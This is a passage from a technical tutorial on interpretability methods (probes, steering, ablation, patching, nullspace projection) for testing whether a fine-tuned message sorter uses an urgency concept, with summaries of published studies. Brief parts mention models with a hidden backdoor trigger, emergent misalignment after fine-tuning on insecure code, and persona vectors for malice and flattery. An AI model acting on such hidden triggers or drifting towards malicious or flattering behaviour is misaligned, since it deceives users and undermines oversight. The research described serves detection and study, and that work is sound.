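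Strong steering can also damage a model in ways unrelated to the concept. When a model writes whole answers, the damage shows up as repetition or ignored instructions. It is harder to see in the sorter, which replies with one word and might answer "urgent" every time even if it no longer processes its input. The investigator can measure how much probability the steered sorter gives to words other than the two labels, and check whether it still ranks urgent messages above routine ones.

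Random directions used as controls have to suit the intervention. For steering, a random vector of the same length is enough. It is a weak control for ablation and patching, because activations in a space with thousands of dimensions hardly vary along a random direction. Intervening on that direction therefore hardly changes them. For this reason, Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, also ablated random directions along which the activations varied about as much as along the probe's direction. None of these ablations reduced a model's accuracy above chance by more than 0.4% of its value, so the larger losses from ablating the probe's direction were not due to the amount of variation removed. For the sorter, the investigator should also test directions for anger and length, since these are the rival explanations.

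### The sentiment direction

All three interventions gave positive results for sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 small and two models from the open Pythia family, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. They used five methods to fit directions on template reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it". In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine between any two of the resulting directions was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the methods found similar directions.

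For patching, they paired positive and negative reviews and swapped only the projection onto the sentiment direction. The table shows how often this reversed Pythia-1.4B's prediction. The real reviews are 460 pairs of phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of human-labelled film reviews. The model had classified all of these phrases correctly.

| Direction | Template reviews | Real reviews |
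|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Difference between two cluster centres | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Each figure comes from the layer where the method worked best, which biases the results somewhat upward. Even so, a direction fitted on a few dozen adjectives reversed more than half of the predictions on real reviews. Distributed alignment search probably did so well because it chooses a direction based on its effect on the output. The difference in means reversed fewer than one prediction in five, so an investigator who tried only that method might have underestimated how much the model uses sentiment.

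Tigges and colleagues tested ablation on Pythia-2.8B, using correctly classified reviews that contained at least one comma, so accuracy started at 100%. Removing the sentiment direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy to 62%. Since chance is 50%, the model lost 38 of the 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. The model remained 12 points above chance after losing the sentiment direction, so it could still get some information about sentiment from elsewhere. The researchers suggest that they may have missed part of the mechanism, or that the model partly repairs itself after the ablation.

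Ablating the direction at commas alone lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the total loss, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. The model apparently stores the sentiment of a phrase at the punctuation mark after it and reads it from there later. The sorter may do something similar with urgency, so an intervention at the last full stop could miss copies stored at earlier commas.

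They also steered GPT-2 small while it continued an enthusiastic review. As they added larger negative multiples of the direction, the continuations became more negative but did not become completely incoherent. They were wary of pushing activations outside their normal range, but the gradual change and the agreement with the patching results made them more confident.

The experiments show that these models use the direction, but not that it is their only representation of sentiment. Tigges and colleagues suspect that the direction could split into more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) follows this up by testing whether the way sentiment is used changes its representation beyond a shared direction, using positive and negative versions of the same event.

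### What survives when one removes a direction

A negative result from ablation is much harder to interpret. Jiang examined the common practice of removing a probe's direction, measuring the loss of accuracy, and treating a small loss as proof that the model doesn't need the concept. That conclusion assumes that the ablation removed the concept from the activations. Fitting a new probe to the ablated activations tests that assumption.

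Jiang ran the test on small models trained on tasks in which the correct internal state is known exactly. In the parity task, the model processes a string of zeros and ones and outputs at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. In the bracket task, it outputs how many brackets are open. In another task, it tracks how a series of moves has rearranged three objects. The models were four-layer networks of five types, including a transformer and Mamba, an architecture that processes text in order and updates a running state.

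The new probes were about as accurate as the old ones. Accuracy stayed at 1.000 after the ablation for the transformer on brackets, and went from 0.987 to 0.988 for Mamba on parity. Across 60 combinations of task, architecture and training run, 58 of the new probes came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. On the bracket task, removing the direction reduced the transformer's task accuracy by nearly a third, even though a new probe could still recover the bracket count perfectly.

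Jiang explains this with an activation of two numbers. Let $y$ be the label, either 1 or −1, and suppose the model stores it twice, so that $h = (y, y)$. A probe reads the first number, and removing the probe's direction leaves $h' = (0, y)$. The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read $y$ from the second number without error. The model's accuracy collapses if later layers read the first number and stays the same if they read the second, but the activation still contains the label in both cases.

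The collapse is still evidence that the model uses the copy in the first number, provided that ablating control directions doesn't do comparable damage. But it doesn't show that the model would fail without the label. The case where nothing happens is more misleading, because the ablation suggests that the model doesn't depend on $y$ when in fact it depends on it entirely.

The result of ablation depends on which direction one removes. In this example, a probe that weighted both numbers equally would point along (1, 1), and removing that direction would leave (0, 0). The choice also matters in the earlier two-number example for urgency. The best direction for reading urgency there, (0.5, 4), had an AUC of 0.94, but a new probe still gets about 0.75 after its removal. Removing the difference in means, (2, 1), gives the two groups the same average, and a new probe does no better than chance.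 The difference in means is therefore the better choice for ablation too. With real activations, the investigator should still fit a new probe, because the averages of new messages will differ somewhat from those of the messages used for fitting.

### Removing everything a linear probe can read

To remove every copy, Jiang used iterative nullspace projection, a method that Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. One fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another probe to what remains, removes that direction too, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance. One then removes all these directions together while the model runs. The loss is given relative to chance:

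$$\text{relative loss} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy after removal}}{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{chance}}.$$

Removing many directions can harm a model regardless of what they represent, so Jiang compared each result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. On parity and the rearrangement task, removing single directions had lowered the small models' accuracy by between 0% and 4.9%. Removing the whole subspace eliminated between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while removing random subspaces eliminated at most 4%. The small losses from removing one direction had therefore been misleading in those nine cases.

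Jiang repeated the test on two pretrained models after fine-tuning them on the tasks. Each activation has 768 numbers, and Jiang removed up to 256 directions.

| Task | Model | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Relative loss | Loss with random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Pythia-160M | 0.981 | 0.538 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Parity | Mamba-130M | 0.980 | 0.635 | 0.89 | 0.013 |
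| Brackets | Pythia-160M | 0.985 | 0.420 | 0.92 | 0.418 |
| Brackets | Mamba-130M | 0.987 | 0.492 | 0.71 | 0.103 |

On parity, a model that starts at 99% accuracy and has a relative loss of 0.71 ends at about 64%, compared with 50% for chance. Removing random subspaces did almost no harm, so the number of directions removed doesn't fully explain the loss. The comparison is less clear for Pythia on brackets, because removing a random third of the activation caused a loss of 0.42.

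These results have several limitations. The removal was incomplete, since only 4 of the 16 training runs on the pretrained models reached chance within the limit of 256 directions. The losses also varied widely between runs of the same model, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on parity. The random subspaces had the same number of directions as the removed ones, but the activations may vary by a different amount along them. The removed subspace may also contain other information that the model needs. The models are small and the tasks artificial, so a concept like urgency in a model with billions of parameters may behave differently. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read, and Jiang cites earlier work in which an attempt to block one kind of nonlinear probe didn't stop another.

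One of the small Mamba models carried information that it didn't need at the layer tested. On the parity task, removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's score to 0.514, practically chance, but the model solved the task as well as before. This is much better evidence that the model doesn't use the information than ablating one direction and seeing no effect would be. However, the result covers only one layer, and the model might have stored the information nonlinearly.

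Jiang also found that the layer where a probe worked best differed from the layer where removing its direction did the most harm. In Pythia-160M on the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but removing the direction caused the largest loss, 30 points, at layer 7. An investigator who chose layer 14 of the sorter because urgency is easiest to read there should therefore also run the interventions at other layers.

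### Patching that works for the wrong reason

Patching can produce the opposite error, in which the output changes although the model doesn't normally use the direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen. A patch along $v$ changes the output if the two inputs have different projections onto $v$ and the output responds to changes along $v$. The direction can meet both conditions by combining what they call a disconnected part, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, with a dormant part, which could affect the output but doesn't normally vary.

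They illustrate this with a tiny network that copies a number $x$. It computes $h = (x, 0, x)$ and then outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The information passes through $h_3$, while $h_1$ is disconnected and $h_2$ is dormant. Take an input of 1 and patch it from an input of 5, along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which ignores $h_3$. The two projections differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two numbers:

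$$(1, 0, 1) \;\rightarrow\; (3, 2, 1), \qquad \text{output} = 2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5.$$

The network now outputs 5, as it would after patching $h_3$, but the patch worked by activating $h_2$, which is always 0 in normal operation.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then gives something to someone, the model names Mary, partly by tracking which name came first. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this task. Yet they used distributed alignment search to find a direction inside that MLP where patching removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, measured in log odds. When they left out the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, the effect fell to 13.5%. Patching the MLP's whole activation slightly strengthened the preference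 for the right name. They also found such directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

In the residual stream, by contrast, the direction they found removed 140.7% of the preference, so on average the model preferred the wrong name. The effect was still 127.5% when they kept only the part that later attention heads read, and copying the whole activation gave 123.6%. They recommend checking more than the final output and looking for directions in the residual stream, because everything the earlier layers contribute at a token has to pass through it.

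Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and regard such directions as discoveries about distributed representations. In the tiny network, they apply the test to the direction (0, 0, 1), which everybody accepts as genuine. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect, so the test would reject a genuine direction.

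That figure comes from applying the patching formula, which assumes a direction of length 1, to the shorter vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector rescaled to length 1 gives the full output of 5, but so does patching with the connected part of the supposedly illusory direction, rescaled in the same way. The test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, so the reply is right that the test isn't a general definition of an illusion. The test is more informative in GPT-2 small, where the connected part has hundreds of dimensions rather than one.

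Wu and colleagues also point out in their reply that the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one that shifts the log odds by half still matters. Wu and colleagues also criticize an experiment on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the source's answer, and a fair test would fit the direction on many pairs and evaluate it on different ones.

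Both sides got similar results for GPT-2 small. Patching in the residual stream changes the answer in 70% or more of cases, and patching in the MLP changes it in about 4%. So they disagree more about how to describe the MLP direction than about where the information is stored. For the sorter, using the difference in means gives some protection against including a dormant direction, which fitting a direction by intervention does not. Activations along a dormant direction have the same average for urgent and routine messages, so they contribute nothing to the difference.

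### Why the map has to be simple

Patching along a direction is a case of a more general method called causal abstraction, which tests whether a network works like a given algorithm. For the sorter, the algorithm might be "decide whether the message is urgent, then give the matching label". The investigator needs a map from the activation to the algorithm's variable, urgent or not. If changing that variable through the map always has the effect it would have in the algorithm, the algorithm counts as a description of the network.

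Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition doesn't require them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a map that can be arbitrarily complex can match any neural network to any algorithm. For example, suppose every message gives the sorter a slightly different activation. A sufficiently complex map could identify the message from its activation and look up whether the message is urgent. To change whether the message counts as urgent, the map could find an activation that makes the sorter produce the desired label. The match would be perfect even if the sorter used only the message's length, because the map would supply the information about urgency.

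A successful match is therefore evidence only if the map is too simple to produce the match by itself. Limiting the map to a single direction is a strict way to ensure this, but it can miss concepts that the model represents in another form. Sutter and colleagues conclude that without the assumption of linearity, nobody has a principled way to balance the map's complexity against the quality of the match. So the model may still use urgency when no single direction works, and a match found with a powerful nonlinear map doesn't prove that it does.

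### Concepts that a probe can read but the answer does not follow

Several studies from 2026 report that a model's activations can contain a concept that its answers do not reflect. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked eight chat models 80 questions about cause and effect with premises that contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe fitted on ordinary questions recovered the answer that follows from the premises at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time, and larger models did no better.

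Ding and Zhang's interventions on Qwen2.5-7B gave mixed results. They measured how much the model's predictions differ between a question and a version with cause and effect swapped. On 30 pairs of ordinary questions, removing the probe-related direction at layer 27 reduced that difference by 96%, whereas removing a random direction left it almost unchanged. So the model does use the direction for something, but changing the projection onto it, even by two standard deviations, had no detectable effect on the answers to questions that contradict common sense. Copying the whole activation from a matching ordinary question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. This result is hard to interpret because layer 27 is at the very end of the 28-layer model, so the copied activation may simply contain the other question's answer.

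*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026) studied Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English, with prompts that take a falsehood for granted. A truth probe at layer 10 was 77% accurate, but removing its direction never restored the correct answer. Removing a direction associated with the false word restored the correct answer in 11 of 25 cases. Removing a random word-independent direction, the direction for an unrelated word, or the direction for the true word never did. Davide and Collovà conclude that a concept can be decodable without controlling what the model writes.

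That conclusion is reasonable, but the truth probe's failure only weakly supports it. We should not expect removing information about truth to make a model more truthful, even if the model relies on that information. Steering towards truth would have been a better test. The ablation also removed only one direction, so by Jiang's argument most of the information may have survived. Removing the false word's direction worked at least partly because it made that word harder to produce.

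Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether a model's activations predict whether it will answer a reasoning problem correctly. Probes fitted on one model predicted this for another with 66% accuracy, and removing the relevant subspace changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the answers. However, always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the probes had found very little. Information that predicts correctness also may not play any role in choosing the answer, since it could reflect how difficult the problem is.

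These studies show that a probe's accuracy is weak evidence about a model's answers. None of them proves that a model ignores a concept, because none reports that the answers stayed the same after the concept became unreadable.

### The order of the tests

Researchers should check the software first. Some libraries return the last layer's activation only after a rescaling step, so a program may read the rescaled vector but change the original one. Adding zero times the direction should leave every answer unchanged.

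Next, the investigator copies whole activations between messages that differ only in urgency and have the same number of tokens. If copying the activation at the final full stop doesn't change the label, the sorter may use urgency information at other tokens, so the investigator can copy those activations too. If that also fails at layer 14, any effect of a single direction there is suspect, as with the MLP in GPT-2 small. If copying does change the label, the investigator patches along only the urgency direction, which is the difference in means, and then along the directions for anger and length for comparison. In an invented result, copying the whole activation changes 80% of the labels, patching along the urgency direction changes 58%, and patching along either of the other two changes at most 5%.

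The investigator then tests whether the model uses the direction by steering along the difference in means and comparing the results with thresholds set in advance. Steering the base model with the same vector could also make it imitate the sorter, but that would test what fine-tuning changed.

Ablation comes last because it takes the most work to interpret. Suppose the sorter gets 90% of the test messages right, half of which are urgent, and removing the difference in means lowers this to 88%. The investigator then fits a new probe. If the probe still detects urgency with an AUC of 0.85, the investigator can't tell from the small loss whether the sorter depends on urgency, and continues with nullspace projection. Suppose that after 30 directions are removed, a new probe is down to chance and the sorter gets 58% right. The sorter has lost 32 of its 40 percentage points above chance, a relative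 loss of 0.8. If removing 30 random directions leaves accuracy at 88%, a relative loss of only 0.05, the sorter probably depends on something in the removed subspace. To find out whether that is urgency, the investigator checks that probes for anger and length still work on the ablated activations. If they fail too, the ablation has removed all three, and the investigator has to repeat it with messages in which urgency, anger and length vary independently.

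## Comparing a concept before and after fine-tuning

The sorter could pass every test so far even if fine-tuning taught it nothing about urgency, because its base model may already represent urgency along the same direction. To find out what fine-tuning changed, the investigator has to compare the sorter's activations with the base model's.

### Making the two models comparable

Both models need to be given exactly the same tokens, including any instruction and the markers that a chat format puts around a message. Otherwise, part of the difference between the activations comes from the prompts. This is easy for the sorter because its base model is also a chat model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared models with and without chat training and gave all of them plain text, so the tokens matched but the chat models ran outside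 their usual format.

The activations also need to share a coordinate system. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the 500th number in an activation usually plays much the same role in both models. Models trained separately have no such correspondence, so the angle between their urgency directions is meaningless. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour. Directions that detected the trigger in one model also worked in others fine-tuned from the same base model, but not in models fine-tuned from a different one.

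Scale can still distort the comparison, because a few numbers in the residual stream are very large and can dominate a cosine. For one pair of models, Tsatsos got cosines between 0.63 and 0.99 depending on which prompts went into the averages. The remedy was to divide each number, in both models, by its standard deviation in the base model.

The investigator then fits a probe on the base model and applies it to the sorter without changing the probe's weights, threshold or rescaling. If the probe's AUC stays about as high, the sorter still carries the information in a form that the probe can detect. A second probe, fitted on the sorter, shows how much detectable information the first misses.

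### Rotation, gap and offset

The AUC combines several changes in one number, and the class averages help to separate them. Let $v_B$ be the average urgent activation minus the average routine one in the base model, and $m_B$ the midpoint between those two averages. Let $v_F$ and $m_F$ be the same quantities in the fine-tuned model. The investigator calculates

$$\cos\theta = \frac{v_B \cdot v_F}{\lVert v_B\rVert\,\lVert v_F\rVert}, \qquad \text{gap ratio} = \frac{\lVert v_F\rVert}{\lVert v_B\rVert}, \qquad o = m_F - m_B.$$

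The angle $\theta$ measures how far the urgency direction has rotated, the gap ratio measures how much further apart the two classes have moved, and $o$ is the offset common to all messages. The earlier two-number example, which uses invented values for the sorter, shows how these three quantities differ.

| | Base model | Sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Average routine message | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Average urgent message | (2, 1) | (5, 5) |
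| Urgent minus routine | (2, 1) | (4, 2) |
| Midpoint | (1, 0.5) | (3, 4) |

The gap has doubled from (2, 1) to (4, 2) without changing direction. The messages have also moved by (2, 3.5) on average, a distance of about 4.0. This offset may have little to do with urgency. For example, the sorter has also learned to reply with a single word, which could shift the activations of all messages alike.

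If an investigator ran only urgent messages through both models and subtracted the averages, the result would be (3, 4). This is the sum of the offset, (2, 3.5), and half the growth of the gap, (1, 0.5), but it points about 27 degrees away from the urgency direction and could easily be mistaken for a new concept. Including equal numbers of routine messages would cancel the contribution from the gap and leave only the offset. Because a raw difference of averages mostly shows the offset, the investigator needs to run both urgent and routine messages through both models to see how the representation of urgency changed.

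The offset shifts all of a probe's scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the AUC, but it can leave the probe's threshold in the wrong place. Suppose the two numbers still have variances of 4 and 0.25 within each class, as in the earlier example. Along (2, 1), the AUC rises from 0.81 in the base model to 0.96 in the sorter. But a threshold halfway between the base model's two averages wrongly flags 27% of routine messages in the base model and 73% in the sorter.

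A larger gap is an improvement only if it grows by a larger factor than the spread. If fine-tuning had also doubled every standard deviation, the AUC would have stayed at 0.81, and the larger gap would only reflect larger activations. The angle between the two models' directions also needs a baseline, because estimates from different messages differ even within one model. If two halves of the messages give base-model directions 25 degrees apart, a 30-degree rotation between models is weak evidence of a change.

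### A probe moved to eight new models

Tsatsos tested how well probes for harmful requests still work after the models are trained further. The study used four base models and two successors of each. One was the chat model released by the base model's developer. The other was a distilled reasoning model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its larger model R1.

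The probes were logistic regressions trained on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words, such as "kill" in reference to a computer process. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing one kind of safe prompt and similarly worded unsafe prompts, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training. The table shows how far the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated, and how much the AUC changed when the base model's probe was applied to the successor.

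| Base model | AUC on base model | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: AUC change | Chat: rotation | Chat: AUC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The rotations range from 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC never falls by more than 0.011, and the size of the rotation doesn't predict the change in AUC. The estimates are rough. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval extends to a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that the intervals are too narrow because the eight training sets overlap. The result held on 1,974 prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, where the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

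A rotation of 30 degrees can lower a probe's AUC only slightly. When the average scores of the two classes are $d'$ standard deviations apart, the earlier formula for the AUC reduces to $\text{AUC} = \Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, rotating the direction between them by $\theta$ multiplies the probe's $d'$ by $\cos\theta$. At 30 degrees the factor is 0.87, which lowers an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.87. A rotation of 60 degrees lowers the same AUC to 0.74.

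In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that newly trained probes found, more than the 82% to 86% calculated from the angles. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that the probe ignores. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory because it rests on four models and the chat models showed no consistent pattern. New probes were still better in every case, by 0.006 to 0.033. The results in the table are stable partly because the successors separate safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than their base models do, which offsets the loss from using an old probe.

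To test whether distillation had rotated harmfulness more than other properties, Tsatsos built 38 control directions by the same method from unrelated labels. Thirty-five of the labels were arbitrary splits of the eight groups into two sets of four. The other three marked prompts of above-median length, prompts that open with "How", and prompts with a capital letter on any word but the first. Distillation rotated the safety direction slightly more than the directions from all 35 splits in three of the four families, and slightly less than all of them in the fourth. The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every family. So the safety direction's rotation of about 30 degrees is no evidence that distillation affected harmfulness in particular.

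Whether the probes detect more than vocabulary depends on the test set. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728, and the base models' probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench, the text classifier scored 0.640, and the probes' margin ranged from 0.20 for the largest model down to 0.03 for Llama. The base models' probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, which partly reproduces the failures Wang and colleagues found. A probe can therefore transfer to a new model while detecting something other than the concept it is named for.

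On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless prompts, although their AUC had hardly changed. An offset common to all the scores would have this effect, but so would other changes in their distribution, and Tsatsos doesn't report the offset. Either way, anyone who reuses a probe has to set its threshold again.

The study involved no interventions and did not measure whether any model refused a request, so its findings concern only what can be decoded. Neither successor was made by training on harmfulness labels, whereas the sorter's fine-tuning targeted urgency directly. The investigator should therefore expect urgency to change more than unrelated properties, and should compare it with controls such as product names, message length and anger. If urgency rotates by 30 degrees and the controls by 5, fine-tuning has probably done something specific to urgency,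 but the same 30-degree rotation is little evidence of that if the controls rotate as far.

A probe may also still work after fine-tuning because the model has barely changed. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tried models trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone. Their activations had cosine similarities of at least 0.9998 with those of the base models, and the probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002. Such models can't be used to test whether a probe still works after a substantial change.

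### How much fine-tuning reuses

Several studies suggest that fine-tuning mostly builds on what the base model already has. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) studied small models whose abilities could be controlled. In one task, pretraining taught a model to count how often a letter, nearly always *a*, occurs in a string. Fine-tuning then trained it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

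Models trained on few examples of counting b used this shortcut, and failed on strings where it didn't hold. After fine-tuning they no longer gave the number of a's, but a linear probe could still recover that number from their activations. When the learning rate had been low, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues call a small addition like these neurons a "wrapper". The sorter might have one too, with a general representation of urgency surviving unchanged in its middle layers while a small addition elsewhere chooses the label by message length.

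They also trained models to write short stories with features such as plot twists, fine-tuned them not to write twists, and then briefly retrained them to write twists again. Before retraining, two of the fine-tuned models included twists in 12% of their stories, the same as a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of retraining, the two models reached 44% and 56%, while the control reached 31%. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth. If each comes from only 16 stories, the difference between 44% and 31% is two stories. The probes provide better evidence, because they could still detect twists after fine-tuning, though less clearly when the learning rate was higher.

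The best-known study of reuse in a full-sized model is *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, by Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024). They gave Llama-7B descriptions of seven boxes and their contents, and asked what one box contained. They found 72 attention heads, the separate units within each layer's attention part, that could do the task when every other head was fixed at its average output. They then tested the same 72 heads in the same way in three fine-tuned versions of Llama. The scores are shares of correct answers.

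| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | The 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | not fine-tuned | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, every weight | 0.82 | 0.72 |

Random sets of heads of the same size got almost nothing right, so all three models still use the original mechanism. Prakash and colleagues report that the 72 heads recover 88% to 97% of the fine-tuned models' performance. For the two arithmetic models, these percentages overstate the reuse. If fine-tuning had not improved the 72 heads, they would still have scored 0.66, which is 80% of the fine-tuned score of 0.82. In Goat, the heads alone account for 7 of the 16 points gained.

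When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models from scratch, they found 175 heads, including most of the original 72. The added heads appeared to serve the same functions as the original ones. Copying the outputs of one group of heads from either arithmetic model into Llama raised Llama's accuracy to that model's, so the models still encode the information compatibly. The evidence supports the paper's claim that fine-tuning enhanced an existing mechanism, though it did so partly by adding many heads.

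Other results limit how far one can generalise. Tsatsos cites a 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues in which the way a model computed a refusal depended on the post-training method, and some methods produced a distinct mechanism. Tsatsos also cites a study by Galichin and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders trained on base models reconstructed the activations of the corresponding chat models 7% to 8% worse. The base models' features remained relevant but were active in different patterns, so a feature that is reused after fine-tuning may not still mean the same thing.

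A model's representations can also change while it works on a problem. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B block-stacking puzzles that replaced the names of actions with unrelated words, such as "attack" for "pick up". Over about 7,000 tokens of reasoning, the activations for each action became more alike across different sets of names. Inserting these later representations early in the reasoning raised accuracy from 33% to as much as 43%.

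QwQ's base model could already adapt its representations in this way before it was trained for reasoning. When Kharlapenko and colleagues fed QwQ's reasoning to the base model, its representations changed in much the same way as QwQ's, only slightly more slowly. The fine-tuned model differs in that it writes the long texts that cause the adaptation. If each model had written its own text, an effect of the text would have looked like an effect of fine-tuning.

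So reuse is a sensible first guess for the sorter. That guess is less safe for a task unlike anything in the base model's training, or for heavy fine-tuning at a high learning rate. The design of many of these studies also makes them more likely to find reuse. An experiment that starts from a direction or a set of heads in the base model can show that it is still there after fine-tuning, but cannot find a mechanism that fine-tuning added elsewhere.

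### Shifts along a trait direction

For the sorter, we care about the gap between two kinds of message, but the offset matters more when the concern is that a model has become more flattering or more malicious in general. Researchers measure the offset with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to find them automatically from a trait's name and description. The procedure generates prompts that draw out the trait or its opposite, then subtracts the average activation of the opposite answers from that of the trait answers.

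To follow a trait through fine-tuning, one keeps the base model's direction fixed. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) gives a procedure for seven traits. For each, it takes 150 activations from prompts that encourage the trait and 150 from prompts that discourage it, and scales the difference in means to length 1 to get a direction $d_t$. If $\bar h_k$ is the model's average activation on a set of test prompts at checkpoint $k$ of fine-tuning, and $\bar h_0$ is the base model's, the shift in the trait is

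$$\Delta s_t^{(k)} = (\bar h_k - \bar h_0) \cdot d_t.$$

This is the offset's projection onto the trait direction. In the two-number example, the sorter's offset of (2, 3.5) has a projection of about 3.4 onto the urgency direction, which is one and a half times the base model's gap between routine and urgent messages. By this measure, the sorter has shifted strongly towards urgency on all messages, including the routine ones.

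*Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains why such a shift might change behaviour. Fine-tuning can act like adding a constant vector $b$ to the residual stream. If $b$ is a multiple of a persona vector, this is the same as steering with that persona vector on every input. This could account for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. Moving the model along one existing direction may be an easier way to fit the examples than learning exactly when to write insecure code.

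Anthropic tested persona vectors by fine-tuning two open chat models on data that induced malice, flattery or made-up facts. Some of the data looked unlikely to do so, such as a dataset of wrong answers to maths problems that increased all three traits. Before any fine-tuning, Anthropic could predict which traits a dataset would induce by measuring how strongly it activated the persona vectors. Anthropic says the method "does a good job" of this, but its announcement gives no correlation or error rate.

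A further experiment is more convincing because it used ordinary data. Anthropic scored samples from a million real conversations by how much training on each was expected to increase a trait, then fine-tuned models on the highest-scoring samples, the lowest-scoring ones and a random selection. Models trained on high-scoring samples showed more of the trait than those trained on random ones, and models trained on low-scoring samples usually showed less. The pattern persisted after a language model had removed the samples that openly displayed the trait, so the scores contained information that the language model didn't get from reading the samples. These results show that the scores can rank groups of samples by their effect on a trait, but they don't measure how often a model shifts along a trait direction without showing the trait.

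Steering experiments supported the view that persona vectors causally affect traits. Steering against a persona vector after fine-tuning reduced the trait, but it also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. Steering towards the trait only during fine-tuning prevented much of the change, with little or no loss in that score. Anthropic's explanation is that the added vector already supplies the shift that would help the model fit the data, so training builds less of it into the weights.

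All of this assumes that the base model's direction still represents the trait after fine-tuning, which is a safer assumption than it may seem. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers published its intermediate versions. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine of about 0.3 with the final base model's, an angle of more than 70 degrees. That is still far closer than chance, since random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have cosines of around 0.016 in magnitude. Vectors from early in pretraining could also steer the finished chat model, though later ones generally had more effect.

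Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a persona and that post-training only adjusts its strength. Their steering results show that the chat model still responds to directions from the base model. The results don't show whether post-training also created other representations of the same traits, because the experiment tested only those directions.

### The same direction with a new use

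The sorter may have learned something about urgency even if an investigator finds no rotation, no change in the gap and no offset at layer 14. If the company applied LoRA only to layers 15 to 28, layer 14 outputs the same activations in both models for any given message, and fine-tuning changed only how later layers process them.

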